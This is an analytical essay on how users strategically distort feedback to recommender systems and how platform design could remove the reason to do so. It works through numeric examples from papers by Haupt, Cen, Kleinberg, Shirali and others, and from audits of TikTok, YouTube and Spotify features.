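In Haupt and colleagues' main example, a majority and a minority both like mainstream content. Each group also has content of its own, which the other group never likes. The printed example has errors. Its formula makes the "minority" 56% to 58% of users. It also has minority users consuming niche items they dislike in order to be recognised, although under the printed rule a minority user who avoids mainstream content always gets niche recommendations. In April 2026 the economics index EconPapers still listed only the February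 2023 version of the paper.

The central idea survives with different numbers. Let the minority be 45% of users, and let the recommendation phase count 1.8 times as much as the cold start. The tastes are:

| | Majority content | Mainstream content | Niche content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority users like | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Minority users like | 0% | 90% | 90% |

Suppose majority users consume honestly, while minority users consume only the niche items they like. The platform concludes that only the majority likes mainstream content. It infers that anyone who consumed a niche item belongs to the minority, and recommends niche content to them. Anyone who consumed mainstream or majority content, but nothing niche, gets majority recommendations.

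When a user's record is blank, the platform has to estimate how likely the user is to belong to each group. A minority user leaves a blank record with probability e^(−0.3), or 74%, and a majority user with probability e^(−0.633), or 53%. Given the sizes of the groups, 53% of blank records belong to the minority. Recommending niche content to users with blank records is worth 0.53 × 0.9 = 0.48 on average, and recommending majority content is worth 0.47, so the platform narrowly prefers niche content.

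Would a minority user now want to watch mainstream content? If they avoid it, they always get niche recommendations, and their total payoff is

0.9/3 + 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.92

If they consume honestly, they gain another 0.3 during the cold start. But there is now a 19% chance that they will consume something mainstream and nothing niche, in which case the platform will take them for a majority user and recommend content they never like. Their total payoff is then

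0.9/3 + 0.9/3 + 1.8 × 0.9 × 0.81 = 1.91

So they avoid mainstream content, although they like 90% of it. Majority users have no reason to change their behaviour either, so this is an equilibrium.

### A trap for everyone

The minority's caution keeps useful information from the platform. Mainstream content would suit 90% of people with blank records, whichever group they belong to. The platform values this content at only 0.42 for them, because it has no record of a minority user consuming any.

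In another equilibrium of the same example, everyone is honest. The platform then learns that both groups like mainstream content, and recommends it to people whose group is unclear. Watching something mainstream no longer counts against minority users, so they have no reason to avoid it. The table compares total payoffs in the two equilibria with those from showing everyone mainstream content after the cold start.

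| | Minority user | Majority user |
|---|---|---|
| Minority avoids mainstream content | 1.92 | 1.48 |
| Everyone is honest | 2.22 | 2.30 |
| Mainstream content for all | 2.22 | 2.25 |

Everyone does worse when the minority hides its tastes, and majority users lose the most. More than half of majority users leave blank records and then get niche recommendations, which they never like. Haupt and colleagues make a similar point with their own numbers, and find that a platform could come close to the best possible result without personalising.

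A minority user can't do better by starting to watch mainstream content alone. If one does so while the others keep avoiding it, that user's payoff falls from 1.92 to 1.91.

A platform that anticipated this behaviour could choose a better rule. Haupt and colleagues prove that anticipating users' strategies never lowers total welfare in their model. But to choose that rule, the platform would need to know the true mix of tastes among its users, and its data come from people who may already be hiding their tastes.

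### How much weight can the example bear?

This equilibrium holds only under certain conditions. If the minority were less than about 44% of users, the platform would show majority content to people with blank records, so avoiding mainstream content would no longer protect anyone. Avoidance is also worthwhile only if the future counts at least 1.74 times as much as the cold start. If it counts more than about 1.88 times as much, majority users start to pretend too, watching mainstream items they dislike to avoid leaving a blank record.

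More data would help too. If the cold start were twice as long, a minority user who avoided mainstream content would lose 0.60 during that phase and gain only 0.40 afterwards. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that separating the phases is a simplification, since real platforms keep learning after the cold start. In *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, Haupt (2025) studies what happens to market concentration and inequality when a platform has only noisy information about who belongs to a majority and who to a minority.

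Haupt and colleagues' more general theorem doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose the platform recommends at least two kinds of content, no user is indifferent between them, and every user has some chance of liking and of disliking an item of each kind. Then honest behaviour by everyone can't be an equilibrium if users care enough about the future. Pretending costs them something only during the cold start, while its benefit grows with the weight they put on later recommendations. (Honesty survives in the example above because minority users like mainstream and niche content equally, so the theorem doesn't apply.)

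The theorem implies that some distortion is likely, but not that minorities will be the ones distorting or that they will avoid popular content. The TikTok survey offers only indirect support for those claims. Some respondents avoided videos they liked so as not to clog their feeds, but the survey didn't compare minority users with majority users.

### Does pretending hurt others in the same group?

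In the example, minority users harm one another by avoiding mainstream content, because the platform then treats anyone who watches it as part of the majority. If the other minority users watched it, each minority user could watch it too without being treated as part of the majority, and would gain 0.30.

Haupt and colleagues make a much broader claim. According to their theorem, whenever one of two groups distorts its behaviour, each member of that group would do at least as well if the other members were honest. They reason that exaggeration makes the platform overestimate how pronounced the group's tastes are, which makes any one member harder to recognise.

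That can happen, but the theorem does not hold in general. In one counterexample, a service shows popular and niche content equally often. Ninety per cent of users like 60% of the popular items and 40% of the niche ones. The other 10% like 70% of the niche items and none of the popular ones. The future counts three times as much as the cold start.

In equilibrium, the minority consumes every niche item it sees, including the ones it dislikes. The platform then recommends niche content to anyone who has consumed at least one niche item and nothing popular. If the minority consumed only the niche items it liked, the platform would require two niche items before recommending niche content. A minority user who consumes every niche item has a 39% chance of getting niche recommendations when other minority users do the same, and a 9% chance when they consume only the ones they like.

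The others' exaggeration helps this user for two reasons. When minority users consume every niche item, consuming one is stronger evidence that someone belongs to the minority. The platform also overestimates how much the minority enjoys niche content, so it is more willing to risk recommending it. Each minority user's total payoff is 1.03 when they all exaggerate and 0.45 when they are all honest. Majority users do slightly worse when the minority exaggerates, because the platform sometimes mistakes them for the minority.

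So whether pretending hurts the rest of the group depends on what people hide or exaggerate. If they hide a taste that both groups share, the platform loses a safe recommendation. But exaggerating a taste that sets a small group apart can help the platform detect the group.

### When users misunderstand the algorithm

Cen and colleagues accept that it is a strong assumption that users know the algorithm perfectly, but say that the effects they describe "will only be exacerbated" if users understand it imperfectly. That claim is only partly right, and they leave the case of imperfect understanding to future work.

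Users who misjudge the effect of their steering can do more damage. Suppose the original horror fan worries that the service will send her too much horror, so she clicks only on the comedies she likes. The service infers that she is a comedy fan and sends her 99% comedy, but she likes only one comedy in five. She and the service each get a payoff of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 if she had clicked honestly. The result that steering never reduces the service's clicks holds only if users know what their steering will do.

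Old data can also be more reliable when users don't know that the platform has changed. If the service introduced its toxicity filter quietly and the viewer didn't notice, she would go on ignoring comedies. Her click rate would fall to 0.23, as the analyst with the raw log had predicted. The forecast would fail only once she realized something had changed.

Strategic users respond to what they believe about the algorithm, as in the music-player experiment, so a platform's data can go out of date when a news story changes those beliefs, even if the algorithm stays the same. Users sometimes learn the real rules, too. Cen and colleagues give the example of Uber drivers, who may cancel low-paying rides they would otherwise have accepted once they learn that the algorithm doesn't penalise frequent cancellations.

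In the model by Haupt and colleagues, a false folk theory can become true. Suppose everyone in the majority-and-minority example starts out honest, and then a false rumour spreads among minority users that watching mainstream content will fill their feeds with majority content. They believe it and stop watching mainstream content. When the platform retrains on their behaviour, it infers that only the majority likes mainstream content and starts to treat watching it as a sign of belonging to the majority. Minority users who ignore the rumour now do worse than those who act on it.

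## What can users do when the platform rewards time spent?

In the models by Cen and colleagues and by Haupt and colleagues, the platform benefited when its users did. But a platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, whether or not they are glad they stayed. It may know exactly what a user values and still show her something else. She may also struggle to change what it shows her, because she doesn't fully control how long she watches.

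### Longer sessions, less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. When a guest has eaten nearly all the chips, the host can't tell from the bowl whether the guest wants more or hopes the host will move it away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as an impulsive "system 1", which reacts only to the latest item, and a reflective "system 2", which thinks ahead. With probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", an item appeals to system 1 and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to leave.

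After each item, system 2 wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, it gets nothing from further items. Until then, an item is worth v on average. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. If she opens the app, her averages per session are:

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to system 2 = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the items system 2 wanted and the second covers the overrun. With invented values of q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, system 2 wants ten items, and making the content more moreish has these effects:

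| Moreishness p | Items watched | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| any higher | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the user's system 2 predicts a bad session, so the user never opens the app. If a platform kept increasing moreishness, sessions would lengthen steadily until the user abruptly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

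Better content can lengthen sessions too. If p is 0 and q rises to about 0.93, the user again watches 14 items, but now they are worth 7 to her instead of 1. The average session length is the same, so the platform can't tell from it which change it has made. (Moreish content isn't always bad, since a gripping video may also be a valuable one.)

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants its users to be happy and mistakes long sessions for evidence that they are. A platform paid by the minute could make the same choices on purpose, stopping just before people would quit. In either case, users can protect themselves only by staying away, because the feed in this model doesn't respond to what they do.

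### Do people want what keeps them watching?

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. Their answers didn't go to Twitter, so participants had no reason to answer strategically.

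Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithmic feed than with a chronological one. Yet participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets it picked were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier.

Both differences in preference are small. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. The audit is good evidence that time spent and stated preference diverge for political posts, but it doesn't show a large gap across the whole feed.

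People's stated preferences did not favour balance either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by those preferences, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

The audit captured each feed at a single moment. Northwestern University (2026) has since reported a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. The third feed cut exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

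Other studies have found similar gaps. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared the news that Americans aged 18 to 24 said they wanted with the news they engaged with. Of the 38 participants who passed the study's other checks, 34 showed a gap. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) studied a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Viewers watched about the same proportion of the videos they flagged as unwanted as of those they didn't flag. Surveys can also pick up interest that viewing time misses, according to work cited in *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026).

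### Refusing often enough to matter

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how a user with these two systems could steer an algorithm that optimizes only for engagement. In this model, system 2 decides whether to accept a recommendation, and system 1 then determines how long the user stays with it.

Users move first here, which reverses the order of the earlier Stackelberg games. They commit to how often they will accept each kind of item, and the algorithm then chooses the recommendations that bring it the most engagement.

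In one of Shirali's examples, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are hard to ignore. The singer's songs are the tempting kind, a, and the calm music is the valued kind, b. After accepting an item of kind s, she stays with it for 1/α(s) on average, so a low α means a long stay. She always accepts b, and she accepts a with probability f(a).

Each time the algorithm recommends b, it gets 1/α(b) of engagement. Each time it recommends a, it gets 1/α(a) if she accepts and nothing if she refuses, which averages f(a)/α(a). Even if it knows exactly who she is, it will therefore prefer to recommend b only if

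f(a)/α(a) < 1/α(b), which is the same as f(a) < α(a)/α(b)

Suppose she spends 30 minutes on a tempting item and 10 on a valued one. Then α(a)/α(b) = (1/30)/(1/10) = 1/3, so she must accept fewer than one tempting item in three for the platform to favor valued ones. If she accepts half of them, each tempting recommendation brings the platform 15 minutes on average, and it will keep making them. If she accepts a quarter, it gets 7.5 minutes and does better recommending valued items, which bring 10.

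The algorithm has no information about who she is when a session starts, though, and other users may want the tempting items, so it chooses its first recommendation based on how the whole mix of users would respond. Suppose fans of the tempting items refuse the valued ones, and everyone else refuses the tempting ones. Starting with a tempting item then brings 30 minutes from each fan, while starting with a valued item brings 10 minutes from each of the others. The algorithm starts with a valued item only if the others make up at least three-quarters of users.

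A group that large gets what it wants without giving anything up. Its members never have to refuse a tempting item, because the algorithm predicts that they would and doesn't offer one.

### How far ahead must she plan?

People in a smaller group see a tempting item first. Suppose that item is worth 8 to a user in this group, and a valued item is worth 10. A naive user accepts the tempting item because 8 is better than nothing. The algorithm then classifies her as someone who prefers tempting items and keeps recommending them.

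If she refuses the first recommendation, she gets nothing from it. But fans never refuse tempting items, so the algorithm learns that she isn't a fan and switches to valued items. After n recommendations she has 10 × (n − 1), compared with 8n if she had accepted everything, so refusing leaves her better off only from the sixth recommendation on.

Shirali derives the general condition by assuming that the user discounts each later recommendation by a factor γ. Write r(a) and r(b) for what the two kinds of item are worth to her. Accepting every tempting item is worth r(a)/(1 − γ) in total, and refusing the first is worth γ × r(b)/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ > r(a)/r(b). In terms of her effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of recommendations she takes into account, the condition is

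1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

With values of 10 and 8, the right-hand side is 10/2 = 5. Shirali calls this minimum horizon the "burden of alignment". A user who plans further ahead makes one sacrifice and then gets what she values, while a user with a shorter horizon accepts the tempting items indefinitely and her losses keep growing. Shirali describes the second user as being aligned to the algorithm, although she moved first.

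She has to look furthest ahead when the two kinds of item are almost equally good. If the tempting item were worth 9, she would have to look ten recommendations ahead, but she would lose only 1 per recommendation if she didn't. If it were worth 5, looking two ahead would be enough. How long the items hold her attention makes no difference here, because she refuses the tempting one outright.

### What an extra click can do

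Refusal is an expensive message, because she has to give up the item to send it. Shirali therefore adds a button that costs the user a little effort and tells the algorithm she isn't interested. The burden falls to

(r(b) − (r(a) × α(a)/α(b) − c)) / (r(b) − r(a))

where c is the cost of pressing the button. If c is 0.5 in the worked case, the horizon falls from 5 to (10 − (2.67 − 0.5))/2, or about 3.9.

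The button helps her because it lets her accept some tempting items. Without it, she has to turn them down to avoid looking like a fan, so she gets nothing from them. If she presses the button, she can still accept a tempting item almost a third of the time, which is worth 8/3 − 0.5 = 2.17 to her on average.

However, she can't press the button and still watch every time. The click identifies her to the algorithm, but it doesn't change how much engagement the algorithm gets from her. If she accepted more than a third of tempting items, an algorithm that recognised her would still recommend them.

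The button therefore helps least when the temptation is strongest. In the table, she always spends 10 minutes on a valued item, and everything else stays as before.

| A tempting item holds her for | She must accept fewer than | Horizon without the button | Horizon with the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 5 in 6 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 3 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 100 minutes | 1 in 10 | 5 | 4.9 |

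Shirali writes that even a small costly signal "can significantly reduce" the burden. That is true in the first row but hardly in the last.

In this model, it helps to have a way to send a message without giving up the item, but the cost of sending it does no good. Fans want the tempting items and have no reason to imitate her, so the cost isn't needed to deter imitators, which is why economists often value costly signals. By Shirali's formula, the burden would be lowest if the click cost nothing.

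Feedback buttons on real platforms take effort to use, and people seldom use them. De Toni and colleagues found that about 29% of Kuaishou users gave negative feedback on at least one video during the month. Of those, more than 95% flagged no more than one video in a hundred. The researchers suggest the rate may be low partly because flagging takes several taps. About 8% of the people who flagged a video later saw one they had already flagged.

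A platform could also treat such signals as instructions instead of clues to how much engagement it can get. *Compass* (2026) tested a system that shapes feeds around users' reflections on what they are watching. Users saw more of what they had asked for and spent a larger share of their viewing time on it.

### How realistic is the model?

Shirali counts recommendations rather than minutes, and this matters a good deal in the worked case. Someone with exactly an hour to spend could watch two tempting items, worth 16 in total, or refuse the first and watch six valued ones, worth 60. Refusing would benefit them almost at once. The platform would get the full hour either way, so it would have no reason to push the tempting items. The model suits someone who looks at a fixed number of recommendations and stays longer if they are tempting.

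It also has only two kinds of item. On a real feed, a user who refuses celebrity gossip may next be offered pranks and then street fights. If each refusal teaches the algorithm about only one kind of content, she has to make the sacrifice once for each kind. With three tempting kinds, each worth 8, she would be better off only after 15 recommendations instead of five. If the algorithm detected what the three had in common, she would have to refuse only once.

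The model's conclusions depend more than they may seem to on the assumption that the algorithm can identify everyone's strategy. Shirali argues that platforms have enough data to infer how people behave, which is plausible for large groups. But the model treats everyone with the same tastes as a single player, and when that player changes strategy, the algorithm detects the change and adjusts. If one person on a real platform starts refusing tempting items while similar people keep accepting them, the algorithm may treat her refusals as random variation from someone who still likes those items. She might need to refuse many times before it detected the change.

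For simplicity, the algorithm also learns only from whether people accept an item, not from how long they stay. Most real platforms would record the half-hour spent on it as well. If a user accepted one tempting item in four, her refusals would suggest she didn't want such items, but the time she spent on the accepted one would suggest she did. The platform might give the most weight to that time, even though she controlled it least.

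The most doubtful assumption is that system 2 decides whether to accept each item. A listener on a music service chooses what to play first, but a feed with autoplay starts the next video before the user has decided anything. Shirali allows for this by counting everything a user watches on impulse after one decision as a single "item". On TikTok, a whole evening could then be one item, and the user's only decision would be whether to open the app.

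The European Commission has raised a similar concern about TikTok. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it objected to features including infinite scroll and autoplay, and said that some of the app's features fuel the urge to keep scrolling and shift users' brains into "autopilot mode". Tamsut reported in *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children* (2026) that TikTok strongly rejected the accusations.

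If system 2 controlled every choice, people would never accept content they thought was worse than nothing. The formula gives a burden of less than one recommendation for such content, so even a user who didn't plan ahead would refuse it. The model therefore explains why people settle for fairly good content, but not why they watch videos they would rather not have seen, which is the problem Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

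### Who can afford to plan ahead?

Shirali gives every user the same discount factor, but notes that the analysis extends to users whose discount factors differ. In practice, some people have much more to gain from planning than others. Someone who looks at four recommendations on a bus journey gets 32 by accepting tempting items and 30 by refusing the first. If the platform remembers her refusal the next day, refusing can still get her more over a week. But if she wants calm music at work and the singer at home, this memory may not help, and she may have to refuse again in each new session.

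The user also needs to know that refusing will work. Kim and colleagues note that people often struggle with feed controls and have a limited understanding of how their actions shape what they see. The European Commission singled out minors and vulnerable adults in its findings on TikTok, and a child on autopilot is unlikely to plan five recommendations ahead.

People who can't refuse tempting items may also make things harder for those who can. Suppose 80% of users prefer valued items and 20% prefer tempting ones. If everyone in the majority would refuse a tempting item, opening with one brings an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes per user, while opening with a valued item brings 0.8 × 10 = 8. The algorithm therefore opens with a valued item, and nobody in the majority has to refuse anything.

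Now suppose that a quarter of the majority, or 20% of all users, would in fact accept whatever they were shown. Opening with a tempting item now brings 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes, and opening with a valued one still brings 8, so the algorithm switches to tempting items. (Shirali's equilibrium rules this out by assuming that people stick to the strategies they commit to.) Users who can resist tempting items now have to refuse one worth 8 before they get what they want, and those who can't are shown tempting items from then on.

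## Which design changes remove the reason to distort feedback?

When users limit their likes, a platform can switch to a signal they don't yet deliberately control, such as dwell time (how long they stay on each post). Cen and colleagues expect this to become a "cat-and-mouse game" that erodes trust, and some people Li and colleagues interviewed already vary their dwell time on purpose.

The signals that most affect recommendations seem to change. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) found that liking and following personalised TikTok feeds the most, while *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching had the strongest effect. The two studies used different methods, so TikTok itself may have changed less than their results suggest. Meta tells users on a disclosure page, *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, that the system's input signals "change frequently".

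Dwell time may stay more reliable than likes even after users learn that it is tracked, because faking interest in a dull video means sitting through it. Switching to dwell time makes it harder for users to steer their recommendations, but they still have a reason to do so. The cat-lover now has to skip the video instead of just withholding a like.

Platforms could also wait before using new data. Cen and colleagues doubt that this would help, because the users in their model care about where the feed ends up, not when it gets there. But impatient users would respond to a delay. In the majority-and-minority example, minority users avoid mainstream content only if later recommendations count at least 1.74 times as much as the cold start, so a delay that cut that weight from 1.8 to 1.7 would stop them from avoiding it. The delay would also make recommendations staler for everyone.

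### Planning for strategic users

Haupt and colleagues first propose that the platform work out how users will respond to each possible rule, and then choose the rule with the best result. They prove that this never lowers total welfare. The platform could always announce the rule that a naive platform would have used, and users would respond as before, so the best rule must do at least as well. The proof assumes that the platform knows the true mix of tastes (a "correct prior" in economics). It also covers only total welfare, so one group could still lose.

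A correct prior is hard to get from data that users have already distorted, but a rough guess can be enough. Suppose that, in the majority-and-minority example, the platform assumes that minority users will watch what they like and that they like 30% of mainstream content, when they really like 90%. This guess is just high enough for the platform to recommend mainstream content to people who watched nothing in the cold start and to people who watched only one mainstream item. A minority user now gets a total payoff of 2.18 by watching mainstream content and 1.92 by avoiding it. Once minority users start watching it, the platform can use the new records of their real tastes to correct its guess.

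One good guess is enough in this example because honest behaviour is also an equilibrium. Where it isn't, the platform would have to correct for distortion indefinitely, so it would need a model of what each user is trying to achieve. Cen and colleagues think this is unrealistic for something like a social media feed, where people differ widely and can respond in many ways to many possible posts.

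The available methods also usually assume that the decision-maker already knows what people value and how hard it is for them to change their behaviour. A bank can plausibly assume that every applicant wants the loan, but a recommender is still trying to find out what its users value. Podimata describes one such method, strategic empirical risk minimisation, which builds people's expected responses into the training of a model. It has done well in experiments but has no theoretical guarantees.

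In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026), a moderator suggests actions to several people whose choices affect one another. The moderator doesn't know at first what these people value, and learns it from whether they follow the suggestions. If people always choose their best option, the moderator can only narrow down the possibilities, because a choice shows which option someone prefers but not by how much. If they sometimes choose a worse option, but less often the worse it is, the moderator can recover their values up to a choice of scale. The people in this model respond to each other but don't try to shape later suggestions.

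### Giving minorities extra weight

Haupt and colleagues also suggest that the platform treat a minority as larger than it is, for instance by training on extra copies of its members' data. Their proposition about this is weak. They claim only that some way of behaving would leave a minority user at least as well off in the cold start, and that some way of behaving, possibly a different one, would do so afterwards. They don't show that users would choose either.

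The effect depends on why users distort their behaviour. In the earlier example of a service with popular and niche content, minority users make up 10% of the total and consume every niche item they see, even ones they dislike, so that the service will identify them. If the service treats them as 20% of users, it recommends niche content to anyone who hasn't watched something popular. Minority users then no longer need to exaggerate to get niche recommendations, so they stop.

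| Payoff per user | Minority | Majority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority treated as 10% of users | 1.03 | 2.22 | 2.10 |
| Minority treated as 20% of users | 2.45 | 1.86 | 1.91 |

Users give honest feedback again and the minority gains a great deal, but average welfare falls because 74% of majority users now get niche recommendations. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that total welfare may decrease.

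Extra weight doesn't help minority users who avoid mainstream content, because the platform has no record of any of them watching it and so has nothing to weight. Extra weight can even make this trap possible. The trap requires a minority of at least 44%, so a 30% minority is normally safe from it, but could fall into it if the platform treated the group as 45% of users.

A later paper by Haupt gives a different argument for extra weight, which applies even if everyone is honest. When the platform measures both groups with the same kind of random error, the share of recommendations that go to minority content can't exceed the minority's share of users, and is often lower. Suppose 20% of users are in the minority, and the typical error is half the distance between the two groups' average signals. Minority content then gets 16% of recommendations, and the platform serves 95% of majority users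 correctly but only 62% of minority users. If the platform measures the minority more accurately than the majority, minority content can get up to twice the minority's share of users.

### Promising not to learn

Users have no reason to skip a video they would enjoy if they believe that watching it will not affect their recommendations. Haupt and colleagues propose an automatic private mode, in which the platform tells users in advance that it will ignore what they do with certain content.

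Such a promise can lead to worse outcomes. They claim it can't, because restricting a player's options "can never introduce new equilibria", but that is false in general. Suppose everyone likes 60% of sports videos, and 40% of users also like every chess video, while the rest like none. The platform recommends chess to anyone who has watched it. If it promises to ignore chess viewing, it can no longer tell who the chess fans are, so it recommends sports to everyone. Chess fans now like 60% of what they get instead of 100%, and nobody is better off. Recommending sports to everyone was not an equilibrium before the promise, when the platform could still do better by offering chess to people who had watched it.

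The paper's own example also shows a drawback. When the platform ignores mainstream content, minority users can enjoy it during the cold start, but the platform has less evidence about who they are and may later stop recommending niche content to people with blank records.

The promise works better in the version of the example where the minority is 45% of users and the platform can recommend mainstream content to anyone it is unsure about. Minority users then have no reason to avoid mainstream content. Their payoff rises from 1.92 to 2.22, and majority users' payoff rises from 1.48 to 2.30. So such a promise works best for content that most people like, because the platform learns little about users from seeing them watch it.

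A platform may not know which content that is, because people have been hiding their tastes. It could run a survey, or make the promise for a trial period and see who starts watching. It could then use the totals to learn what each group likes, without using any one person's viewing to choose their recommendations. Users would need to know which of these uses the promise rules out.

### Choosing what newcomers see

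The third proposal from Haupt and colleagues is to change what the platform shows during the cold start. They look for items that people enjoy and that also reveal differences between groups, but warn that these aims usually conflict.

How quickly an honest user becomes recognisable depends heavily on the choice of items. If one group likes 50% of a kind of video and another likes 40%, it takes about 150 reactions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 about which group someone belongs to, compared with about two if the figures are 90% and 10%.

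But false clicks are also most useful on revealing items. One false click on the second kind of video multiplies the odds by nine, compared with 1.25 for the first kind. Haupt and colleagues' result that more revealing items lead to better recommendations assumes everyone is honest, so it doesn't settle which effect is larger. They also state, without proof, that letting a platform change the cold start never lowers welfare. This is true if the platform anticipates how users will respond, since it could keep the old selection, but a naive platform might pick items that make distortion more tempting.

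### Trustworthy algorithms

Removing the reason to game feedback is not enough to make a good recommender. If YouTube recommended only videos that everyone disliked, users would do best by ignoring them all, which is also what they would do naively. Cen and colleagues therefore define a κ-trustworthy algorithm by two conditions:

1. the payoff from behaving strategically is no higher than the payoff from behaving naively;
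2. the payoff from behaving naively is at least κ.

Both payoffs are long-run values, calculated for the worst outcome the algorithm might converge to. A higher κ means the honest user is better off.

The horror fan who likes one comedy in five gets 0.5 by clicking honestly and 0.79 by ignoring comedies. The first condition fails, so the film service isn't trustworthy for her at any κ. If the service allowed for horror fans who occasionally click on a comedy, she would get 0.79 by clicking honestly, and the service would be 0.79-trustworthy for her. It would still fail for someone who liked two comedies in five. Cen and colleagues accept that an algorithm can be trustworthy for one user and not for another.

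They recommend two interventions and support both with informal arguments. One is to let users choose among several algorithms, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds. A platform can't easily tell whether someone is in the mood for junk or for something healthy, but that person can pick a feed to match. Some people already improvise separate feeds. One participant in the music study by Cen and colleagues kept many YouTube accounts so that opening links from friends wouldn't affect the participant's own recommendations.

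Users can ignore an algorithm they dislike, so more choice should make the second condition easier to meet. The first condition depends on which feeds are on the menu. A chronological feed that is half horror and half comedy is worth 0.5 to the horror fan, so she would keep steering the personalised one. An all-horror feed is worth 0.8, slightly more than steering gets her, and she could use it without hiding anything. A choice of feeds removes the reason to steer only if one of them, used honestly, is at least as good for the user as the best result she could get by pretending. The platform must also not use her choice of feed to infer what to show her elsewhere.

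The other intervention is an easy-to-use feedback channel that the platform acts on. If people can easily say that their recommendations are wrong, they gain less by distorting their feedback. The platform can also learn from repeated complaints that its user types don't fit someone. Cen and colleagues leave the design of such a channel to others.

### Do existing feedback buttons work?

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used automated accounts to test the buttons on YouTube. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or right-wing politics, and then used one method 40 times to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" cut the topic's share of homepage recommendations by 88% on average, while watching neutral news cut it by 38%. No method had a significant effect on the recommendations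 beside a video.

In a survey that accompanied the audit, 44% of American YouTube users didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. These people may well skip videos they like because they don't know about the easier option.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied one TikTok account's viewing history to several new accounts so that they all started with similar feeds. In a first test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The accounts in the last group watched each video before pressing the button, so the button outweighed the viewing. A user who knew this could enjoy a cat video and then press the button to avoid getting many more.

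The researchers then had some accounts stop objecting to a topic and start watching it again. The topic came back in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had skipped it for 200 videos, and in 5 of 15 for accounts that had used the button. Kaplan and colleagues call this a "relapse", but a person who starts watching again may have changed their mind and want the feed to follow. Someone trying to give up sports-betting videos would want their earlier instruction to hold, and the button gives users no way to say which they want.

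### Can a platform take likes at face value?

Haupt and colleagues argue that a platform can use explicit feedback "without reasoning about user strategizing". Someone who skips a video to steer their feed misses a video they would have enjoyed. If they can give feedback by pressing a button instead, they can watch the video and still steer their future recommendations.

That explains why buttons are better for users, but users can still answer dishonestly. Giving a false like doesn't reduce their enjoyment either, and in the music-player experiment people's use of likes and dislikes changed with what they read about the algorithm. Someone who shares the platform's goals may also exaggerate, such as the listener who likes all five punk songs to make their taste clear.

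The Blink-182 fan wanted more punk, so they gave a thumbs-up that misstated their opinion of the song, and collaborative filtering would pass that error on to other listeners. A platform could reduce the damage by offering separate buttons for "I enjoyed this" and "show me more like this", and using only the first to judge the song. Users would have to believe that the first button didn't affect their own feed, or they would use it to steer their recommendations too.

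### Making the promise believable

How much a user must trust the platform's promise depends on what she could lose. The cat-lover who fears a feed full of cats will watch a cat video only if she is at least 90% sure that the platform will keep its usual mix. A minority user in the 45% example will watch mainstream content if she thinks there is at least about a 4% chance that the platform will ignore that viewing, because she gains little by avoiding it.

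Some promises are also easier for the platform to keep. If everyone watches mainstream content honestly, watching it reveals nothing about a user's group, so the platform gains nothing by breaking its promise. In the chess example, however, the platform would gain a lot by secretly looking at who had watched chess.

Platforms promise varying degrees of protection in their existing private modes. Spotify's *How to enable private listening* says that listening in a private session "won't affect your recommendations". The session ends automatically after six hours, so if someone plays rain sounds for eight hours overnight, the last two could still count towards their profile. For such cases, Spotify lets listeners exclude a playlist, and more recently a single track, from their "taste profile". *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile* says that excluded listens will have "less impact"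 on recommendations, but its sleep music example says they "won't affect" personalised playlists.

The engineering of Spotify's exclusion feature is more reassuring than its wording. *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) explains that Spotify's engineers built the exclusion into the shared systems that describe each listener's taste. Home, Search, Discover Weekly and Radio use those systems, so their teams didn't each have to remember to apply the filter. A few features, such as Recently Played, still use the unfiltered data.

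Resets do less than their name suggests. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) described the tool as a chance to "start fresh", but Fortune (2024) reported that it would not delete users' data. The Mozilla Foundation says TikTok's "refresh" option does not delete data either, and warns that old topics can return after a while. Users who expect this have reason to stay careful about the feedback they give, even after a reset.

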